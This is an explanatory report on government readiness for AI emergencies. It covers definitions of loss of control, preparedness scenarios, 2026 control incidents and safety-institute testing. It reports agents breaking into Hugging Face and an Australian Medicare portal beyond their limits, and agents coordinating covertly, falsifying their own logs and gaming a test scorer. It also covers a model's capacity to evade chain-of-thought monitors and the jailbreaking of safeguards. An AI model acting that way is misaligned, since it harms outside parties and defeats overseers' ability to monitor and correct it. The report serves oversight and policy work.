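# Government capacity for AI emergencies: safety institutes, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and crisis response

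## Two kinds of AI emergency and what governments need for both

An artificial intelligence (AI) emergency is a fast-moving event in which an AI system causes serious harm, helps a person cause it, or escapes human control. Governments already run fire services, disease surveillance and nuclear inspectorates for other sudden dangers, but the equivalents for AI are new. The UK government launched its AI safety institute, which tests advanced AI models and advises the state on their risks, in November 2023.

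Whether such bodies would help in a crisis depends on state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Capacity requires trained staff, timely information, money, legal authority and practice. A minister with the legal power to switch off a data centre could still fail to use it if nobody in the ministry learned in time that there was a reason to.

Most of the work addresses two dangers, mass-casualty events and loss of control. A mass-casualty event kills or seriously injures many people, whether a person misused an AI system or the system itself caused the harm. Loss of control is harder to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, applies the term to situations in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.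 According to the report, a system must be capable of undermining human control, have a propensity to do so, and be deployed where it has the opportunity. The report concentrates on systems that actively work against their overseers and largely sets aside passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that oversight becomes a formality.

Two other official definitions are looser because neither requires recovery to be difficult. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which guides companies in complying with the EU AI Act, defines it in nearly the same way. Under either definition, an agent ignoring its instructions for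 one afternoon might count as loss of control.

### Degrees of loss of control

That looseness makes it harder for an official to decide whether to alert a minister. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tried to fix this by examining how people describe loss of control. They read 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They then compared the 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and proposed three degrees of loss of control.

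Deviation covers events that do some harm but take few resources to stop. For example, a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, though doing so may take enormous resources. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. It covers the other four scenarios, which all involve human extinction.

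The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is a sum of money, about $1.4 billion. The US Department of Homeland Security decided in 2011 that a cyberattack on data became a national-level event at $1 billion in losses, and the Apollo group adjusted that figure for inflation. At the other end it priced extinction at $550 trillion. Because the amounts differ so much, the group used a logarithmic scale:

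score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

On this scale the $1.4 billion boundary scores 62, the cheapest of the 12 scenarios (around $30 billion) scores 71, and extinction scores 100.

Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate on both axes. Every scenario therefore falls on the diagonal, and the chart cannot show an event that is terrible but quickly stopped. They also concede that extinction may be over-represented among the 12 scenarios because it is unusually easy to price. I would not rely on the scores, but the vocabulary is still useful.

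Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) does not count Deviation as loss of control, because none of the 12 scenarios fell below the $1.4 billion line. Many events below that line are better called control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and breaches limits its operator had set. Governments have a reason to record these events even when they need no emergency response, since some may be early signs of something worse. The playbook warns that grouping events of different severity together can lead to overreaction to minor failures and poor preparation for grave ones.

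### Cause and scale

An AI emergency could start with a person misusing a system or with the system itself acting outside human control. Either could in principle kill many people or cause human extinction. Public debate often confuses the cause with the scale of harm, and people tend to assume that "misuse" means a limited attack and "loss of control" means extinction.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes a hypothetical case for planning a response to misuse that could kill many people. A company publishes the weights of a powerful model, which are the learned numbers that anyone can use to run it. The company has added safeguards against questions about biological weapons, but users find a way round them, and the model helps someone develop a pathogen.

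Misuse could also lead to extinction if someone instructed a highly capable system to undermine human control, or deliberately released one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts deliberate release among the routes to loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists malice, a belief that humans should have less control over AI, and emotional attachment to the systems as possible motives. This combination of misuse and loss of control is also hypothetical, and nobody knows how common such motives are or whether people who hold them could succeed.

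The Apollo group's example of an AI system that itself causes many deaths is one that escalates a military conflict until both sides are bombing each other. The devastation would be great, but the rest of the world could probably contain it. Harm on that scale remains hypothetical, though AI systems have already caused smaller incidents themselves. Between May and July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that no human directed the individual steps.

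The remaining combination, a system that causes extinction by itself, is the one most people associate with loss of control. In Wasil and colleagues' hypothetical version, a company lets an AI system automate its research, the system becomes too capable for its supervisors to control, and it eventually releases a series of pandemics to weaken any resistance. They call this scenario quite unlikely but include it to show the kind of threat a government would face.

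Some emergencies involve both misuse and loss of control. A foreign state might steal a model's weights, rush to build on them without safeguards, and lose control of the result. A government that assigned misuse and loss of control to separate offices would need both to work on the response.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the UN panel wrongly treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure of model alignment (the match between a system's goals and human intentions) rather than of corporate oversight, and that this pushes ordinary company liability aside. They have a point about the phrase "the system itself", because an AI agent has the access that some company gave it or failed to deny it. But the panel also names neglected basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. An emergency office needs both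 accounts, because it has to establish which company pays for the damage and work out how to stop the agent.

### Two ways of setting priorities

Governments cannot prepare equally for every danger, and people who agree on the facts may still rank the dangers differently. Harm-threshold framing ranks them by the chance of passing a stated level of harm, such as 50 deaths, and several US state laws now contain such thresholds. Extinction framing ranks them by the chance of an outcome from which humanity could not recover, even if it did not kill everyone. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points out that if regaining control were impossible, humanity might survive but be permanently marginalized.

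Suppose, using invented numbers, that a biosecurity programme would cut the chance of an attack that kills 100 people from 10% to 5%, and a containment programme would cut the chance of human extinction from 0.2% to 0.1%. With the threshold set at 50 deaths, the biosecurity programme reduces risk by fifty times as much, five percentage points against a tenth of a point, because every event above the threshold counts equally. If only extinction counts, the biosecurity programme reduces no risk at all. Multiplying probability by deaths gives an expected five lives saved by the biosecurity programme and, with a world population of about eight billion, eight million by the containment programme. However, the eight million figure depends entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

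The framings also differ in what counts as success. Under a harm threshold, success means fewer events above the threshold, and officials can count those events and learn from each failure. Success under the extinction framing means preventing something that has never happened, so there is no base rate to improve on, and a failure would leave no second attempt. Officials therefore have to judge progress by precursors, such as a model's behaviour in tests.

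The evidence from those tests is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three coauthors independently rated each study on whether it measured what it set out to measure, covered the whole property, and produced findings that would hold outside the laboratory. No study scored high on the last criterion. The overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not a probability. Situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible.

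The models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review provides little evidence about the agents of 2026. Uuk and colleagues also suspect that there may never be strong advance evidence of the most dangerous properties, because running a fully realistic test of whether an AI can escape would be irresponsible. Some experts find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect the dangerous behaviour first.

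Sceptics can still want protection against loss of control, and the best reason is that eight of the Apollo group's 12 concrete scenarios stop short of extinction. These eight include engineered pandemics, war and the disruption of critical infrastructure, and several would pass a threshold of 50 deaths many times over. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, made a similar case in October 2025. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, he said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm.

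Some of this protection also costs the sceptic little, because one laboratory can test for both misuse and escape. Tests of how well a model persuades people, or copies itself to new machines, are relevant to both. But Uuk and colleagues themselves advise regulators with tight budgets not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence.

### Six functions of an emergency system

An AI emergency requires the same six steps whatever its cause and however a government frames it. Gruetzemacher sorts the existing work on loss of control into detection, verification, response and recovery, an order that closely follows the standard US guidance on computer security incidents. AI emergencies need two more explicit steps, reporting and deciding, because the company that notices a problem seldom has the authority to decide what happens next.

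| Function | Who performs it for AI |
|---|---|
| Notice | Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, with AI safety institutes as a second pair of eyes |
| Report | Developers, which notify the authorities, and employees who go to the authorities themselves |
| Assess | AI safety institutes, with help from intelligence agencies |
| Decide | Heads of government, ministers and their security advisers |
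| Act | Developers and data-centre operators, by choice or under a government order |
| Recover | Civil emergency agencies, health services and the operators of damaged infrastructure |

Most of the actors at the top of this table are private companies. If a developer misses a warning or keeps quiet about it, the institute has little to assess and the minister has nothing to decide. The state can still learn of a biological attack when patients arrive in hospitals, but an AI system evading its limits inside a company's own computers may produce no outside sign until late.

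Recovery, the last row of the table, depends on the scale of the harm. After an ordinary disaster, it can take years and still succeed. If regaining control is impossible, governments cannot plan for recovery, so Gruetzemacher concludes that they must do the work beforehand. One of his examples is a physical shutdown switch for energy infrastructure that stays under human control. Such measures are meant to make recovery possible, though still very costly.

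The idea of applying this kind of planning to AI goes back to the 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues. They defined AI emergency preparedness as the ability to detect and prepare for time-sensitive national security threats relating to AI. They borrowed from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts routinely prepare for threats without knowing what form they will take or when they will come. For each threat, they wrote a scenario, asked how the US federal government would detect it and respond, and listed what was missing. The three scenarios, described above, were loss of control in a company that automates its research, the theft of model weights, and a biological weapon built with a public model.

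The outcome of the loss-of-control scenario depends heavily on the early steps. The company's previous model made its research two to three times faster, and early estimates suggest a tenfold speedup from the new one. Tests indicate that the new model is nearly able to deceive the scientists who oversee it and may soon be able to hack its way out. The safety team asks to slow down, but the leadership refuses because a less careful competitor might get there first. Some employees are alarmed enough to go to the government, but they do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

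Wasil and colleagues suggest that officials could learn of this in time by interviewing researchers at the top three to five developers every month, testing the models themselves, requiring reports from companies, staffing a whistleblower hotline and watching public sources. In 2024, safety institutes' access to companies' internal models was entirely voluntary. Once the government knew, it would have about 48 hours to halt development, secure the weights and bring AI and national security experts together, but it would do best to step in before the research began to accelerate. Early warning matters even more for stolen weights, because no government can recall a copied file, and the measures the paper proposes for that case are nearly all preventive.

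Its ten recommendations include an emergency preparedness unit, regular drills, and auditors stationed inside AI companies, modeled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. It also notes that the US government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risk.

All of this depends on assumptions that the paper states openly, including that AI could greatly speed up AI research and that developers might be unable to control the goals of their systems. Wasil and colleagues argued only that these assumptions were plausible enough to plan for. A sceptic who rejects them can still find the gaps worrying, because an employee would also need someone to call in the bioweapon case. The exercise was done on paper, so it could not measure how long a real company would take to notice that its AI agents had escaped, or to tell anyone.

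## What the 2026 incidents showed about detection and delay

Four dates show how quickly people detect and report an AI incident: when it happened, when the AI company detected it, when the affected party or government heard, and when the public heard. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had control incidents in 2026, and many of these dates are now public. They show the actual length of delays that Wasil and colleagues could only imagine in their scenarios.

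### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 AI agents broke into it while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test as a set of 898 exercises in which an agent had to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI ran the agents on isolated virtual computers without internet access. It had also turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability.

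Some of the exercises were impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that the agents later discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found a route to the internet and a way to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to prevent both. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold something useful, and between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of its servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

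OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this. Its separate technical report dates the first improvised message between agents to 12 May. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the same series of tests, and they worked out that agents were passing messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had crashed an internal service, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They cleaned up the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July, before the managers in charge of the response understood that agents were cooperating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure both to see warning signs and to act on them. The failure to act seems more important to me,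 because the 27 June alert worked and responders correctly identified its source.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert went off at OpenAI because agents were attacking the company's own research systems. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in, so the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, wrote that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face informed it several weeks later, but OpenAI says the gap was nine days from the start of the intrusion and that its own alert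 started the investigation.

Detection was partly luck. According to the technical report, the attack on OpenAI's own systems played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so if the agents had left those systems alone, the alert of 19 July would not have sounded. Stopping the agents also took time. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but then found another version still running on 29 July.

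OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. They spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Those agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not help them.

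Reading logs may not be enough to catch the next incident. The agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. The investigators also had so much text to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

OpenAI set the study period as 26 June to 13 July and could redact non-public information. OpenAI's own investigation and the events in May were out of scope. METR could therefore explain how the agents came to attack Hugging Face but not why OpenAI's staff had let the tests go on. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. The investigators disclosed that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some judgment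 calls in the editing.

### The Medicare breach

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched its records of earlier training and testing for other victims. In mid-August it found that its agents had been getting into Australian government websites in June, and it apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The most serious case involved Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the answer in published statistics, so it broke into the non-public part of a Medicare statistics service.

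In OpenAI's account, quoted by Gibson (2026) in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own, but did not reach individual patients' records. OpenAI also listed three other public bodies whose sites its agents had used, with less serious results. At one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls.

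Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay almost hour by hour, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government later tabled in parliament. The breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email the following afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. They began testing the claim after the weekend, on Monday 14 September, and confirmed the vulnerability the next day.

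The news took nine days from the email to reach the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach at the United Nations in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia), as SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Ministers' staff had been worrying that OpenAI would announce it first.

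Australia complained that OpenAI had taken nearly three months to disclose the breach, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Disclosure took 83 days, of which up to 54 passed before OpenAI knew of the breach and at least 29 afterwards. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), OpenAI has since admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. Even after the wait, the notice was inaccurate. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but less than three weeks later it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

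After OpenAI apologized, Albanese said the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). His government's nine-day delay would be much easier to fix than OpenAI's 83-day delay. A staffed address for AI incidents, with a rule about whom to alert at any hour, would have removed most of the nine days. Wasil and colleagues had imagined a similar problem, in which alarmed employees did not know whom to contact, but in this case it was one of the world's largest AI companies that used a general inbox.

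On 16 September, between the email and Albanese's speech, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, which Wheatley describes as a way for users to report misaligned behaviour. OpenAI released six examples of its own with it, all from the previous six months and involving models still in development. Agents had invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes from the people supervising them. OpenAI argued that decisions about the pace of AI should rest on evidence that people outside the leading companies can examine. That is a good principle, but a company that writes its own reporting framework also decides when to disclose each case. When the framework came out, OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for a month and the public had not yet heard of it.

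### Incidents at Google and Anthropic

Less is public about Google's case. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. They do not say when the hacking happened, when it was detected, or when the three companies learned of it. Either Google or the lab could have raised the alarm, and each might have expected the other to do it.

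In October, Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its models. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy did not load, so the model looked for the real form, found it on the State Department's public site and used it. In May and August it sent the department 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems.

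Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected the false tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay, which Hoefer puts at roughly two months. A false tip does little damage by itself, but detectives could have spent those months pursuing it.

### An attack directed by people

For comparison, the best-documented case of misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Hackers the company judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the AI did most of the technical work. They succeeded in a few cases. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic closed the accounts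 it identified, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. All these dates come from the account it published on 13 November 2025.

| Incident | Happened | Company detected it | Affected party heard from the company | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Internal alert 19 July, link made 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
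| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Gemini and three companies | No date given | No date given | No date given | Nearly two months later |
| Anthropic model's visa applications | May and August 2026 | No date given | No date given | October |
| Anthropic model's false police tip | July 2026 | Late September | Early October | October |
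| Hackers using Claude Code | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September | Over the next ten days | 13 November |

In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, the longest delay came before the company knew about the incident. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened that delay. It might have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI then took to write to Services Australia, if the law had covered the breach.

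The table probably makes detection look faster than it is, because it can include only incidents that somebody noticed. OpenAI found the Medicare breach when it searched billions of old test and training runs in response to the Hugging Face affair. Without that search, the breach might still be unknown.

None of the control incidents caused mass casualties. The harm was to computer systems, private data and officials' time. They also don't meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, since nothing in these accounts suggests that stopping the models was extremely costly once people decided to do it. The table is not a forecast of how long a deadly incident would go unnoticed. An attack that put people in hospital would attract attention sooner, while a more capable agent might be better at hiding.

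### Who notices first

The cases only partly fit the expectation that victims and security services will notice misuse first, because attacks leave damage, and that developers will notice control incidents first, because the evidence is in their own logs. As expected, OpenAI found the Medicare breach and Anthropic found the false tip, though both did so long after the event. But Hugging Face, the victim of a break-in, identified it before the developer did, and in the espionage case the developer spotted the misuse itself.

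Differences in monitoring are part of the explanation. The hackers were customers of a commercial service that Anthropic monitors for abuse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test without the automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. When OpenAI later ran that review on records of the incident, the review flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions. The company was supervising its unreleased models, which included its most capable, less closely than the ones it sold.

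If attackers ran a model on their own computers, no company would see their requests, and the first sign of misuse would be the damage. The damage would also be the first sign if an attacker needed only a few innocent-looking answers from a chatbot and did the rest by hand.

### Warning signs

Intelligence agencies have a method for problems like this, called indications and warning. Analysts decide in advance which signs would precede an attack and then watch for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, applied the method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, in February 2026, before any of this year's incidents. They proposed seven indicators:

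- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing a goal its operators did not intend while appearing to behave.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get round human control.
- **Deception:** systematically creating false beliefs in people.
- **Self-preserving behaviour:** acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorized resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or data beyond what the operator allowed.
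- **Goal misgeneralization:** competently pursuing the wrong objective in a situation unlike those in training.
- **Drift:** gradually losing good behaviour as a system goes through cycles of deployment.

The Hugging Face agents showed at least three of these. They took credentials and administrator rights, they coordinated against the limits OpenAI had set, and their attempts to falsify their own records look like scheming. Whether they showed deception is less clear, because they were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer and the definition refers to humans. The Medicare breach is a clear case of unauthorized resource acquisition. The visa applications fit only goal misgeneralization, and even that is a guess about what went on inside the model, which may simply have been finishing the job it was given.

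Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also proposed a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Levels 2 and 3 cover isolated and then repeated incidents in systems that people use. The description of level 4 lists widespread incidents of that kind, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

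The Hugging Face incident is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, yet it combined three indicators with concealment and damaged another company, which suggests level 4. The scale depends on tests staying contained, but nearly all of the year's control incidents began in training or testing and reached real systems outside. A revised scale could grade an event by what the agent reached, regardless of where the event began.

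The indicators work better as early warnings. An agent had obtained unauthorized internet access by 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI later reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible and found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment and sent each other unauthorized messages. Someone with the think tank's list and access to those records would have had good reason to raise the alarm in May or June. But only OpenAI had the records, and an official outside the company would have seen nothing until Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July.

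## Government AI safety institutes: what they test and what access they have

Governments try to detect such warning signs themselves mainly through AI safety institutes. The institutes' engineers and scientists test models, ideally before public release, to try to find out how people could misuse them and what the models might do unprompted. How much they learn depends largely on the access the company gives them.

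### One test of an unreleased model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the company released it on 3 September 2026. The arrangement was voluntary, and no British law required OpenAI to hand over the model. AISI says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere each have a memorandum of understanding with the British government that includes a commitment to work with the institute.

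The results appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. In one set of tests, AISI examined whether Astra was able to hide misbehaviour from monitoring software. Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and the software checks it for signs of misbehaviour. This monitoring fails if a model can do hard reasoning without writing it down or can control what it writes.

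AISI gave Astra competition mathematics problems and made it answer without written reasoning. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems rated at 30.9 minutes of work, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. AISI then told both models to follow a constraint on how they wrote their chain of thought. Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%, though Astra's control weakened considerably over longer reasoning.

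AISI's staff could mostly follow Astra's raw reasoning, but they found it more compressed than earlier models' reasoning, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. They also noticed that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing during long simulated cyberattacks. Outsiders normally get these summaries instead of the raw text, so a monitor that relied on them would have had little to read.

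AISI concluded that Astra has capabilities that could help it evade monitoring. It did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it made no claim about that. AISI ran out of time to complete the agentic tests, in which a model works through a long task with tools. The mathematics figure may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data.

A second set of tests concerned behaviour. AISI put Astra in simulated workplaces and watched whether it stayed within its instructions. Astra never sabotaged AI safety research and seldom refused to help with it. Other simulations went less well. On 28 September AISI reported that Astra engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the real target relies on.)

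That finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test built from the hardest tasks in the exercise that led to the Hugging Face break-in, with decoy targets placed nearby. Sol went for the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Both results could be right, because OpenAI strengthened its alignment training after the break-in, and a model may learn to avoid one kind of trap without becoming more careful in general.

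If Astra attacked only because it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, AISI's simulations are poor evidence of what it would do to real ones. But OpenAI noted in the system card that models from other companies had wrongly described real environments as simulated before taking actions outside their task. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out.

OpenAI did not have to act on these findings. Its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, but because of its own assessment that the model might reach "Critical", the level in OpenAI's safety framework for a model that can break into well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI published the card, which included AISI's warnings, on the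 day it released the model to customers.

### What the changes of name did

AISI began as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. The government said then that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts of mandate in 15 months, first from broad AI safety to narrower national security concerns and then with the formal change of name. Loss of control remained part of its work after both shifts, and since the renaming AISI has published tests of whether models can copy themselves, break out of the isolated computers they run on, and sabotage research.

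The US institute began as the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a more commercial mission. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas as adoption of AI across the US economy, support for American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of US AI from adversaries.

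In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered all federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The order gave CAISI its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Unlike the previous renaming, this one left the mandate much the same.

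NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out that mandate. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign systems and represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". The listed risks do not include loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" makes it hard to add because the evidence for it is still thin. CAISSI's staff still do some work relevant to loss of control, including research on how AI agents cheat in tests.

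The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, has a separate Super Intelligence Security Center. The NSA created it in 2023 as the AI Security Center, mainly to protect American AI systems from foreign attackers.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator, unlike AISI and CAISI. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which belongs to a government agency for information technology, writes guidance on how to evaluate AI systems but cannot require companies to submit to testing.

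All four belong, directly or through their governments, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has also dropped "safety" from its name. AISI (2026) lists the other members as Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, and reports that the network completed its first guidance on best practice around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul.

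A country may have an AI safety institute that can do little testing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) scored 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness, using public information up to the end of August. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organization and worse on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do once deployed. Because the method counts only what governments have published, it would miss a capable team that works in secret.

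### Testing for misuse

A misuse test must measure how much a model can help an attacker and how well its safeguards prevent this. For biology, the cheapest method is an exam. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions that virologists had written for the biosecurity group SecureBio about troubleshooting virology experiments. A response counted only if it picked every correct statement and no incorrect one. Astra scored 55.78%, while the 36 virology experts SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%.

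But a high exam score does not mean that a beginner with the model could do the laboratory work. Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving the model to some people but not others and comparing what they manage to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that did this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

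That result should lower confidence in exams as a measure of danger. It does not settle the question for Astra, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and, with 153 people, could have missed a modest effect. The results came out in February 2026, after newer models had replaced the ones tested. An institute that has a model for only days before release cannot run such a trial in time, so it relies on exams and expert judgment. NIST is consulting until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift.

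Safeguards also make capability harder to measure, because a refusal is scored the same as a wrong answer. In OpenAI's test of 60 questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon, Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When the company counted the model's 16 refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. Without refusals, the model's score would lie somewhere between the two, and a tester who can use only the public version has no good way to find out where.

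Evaluators test safeguards by trying to get round them. SecureBio found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that unlock many kinds of forbidden request. The technique worked against the best-defended systems. In October AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data was effective for protein models whose weights anyone can download, but that a user could potentially undo this with further training.

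Cyber tests are closer to real attacks, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked. Irregular, a security company, set Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, and that neither defeated a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts got further with much more computing time. They had Astra attack a widely used browser with up to 64 helper agents, and gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release.

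That gap probably comes partly from the targets and partly from effort. AISI has shown that raising an agent's compute limit changes both its measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. An institute with a small budget could therefore clear a model that a well-funded attacker would find very useful.

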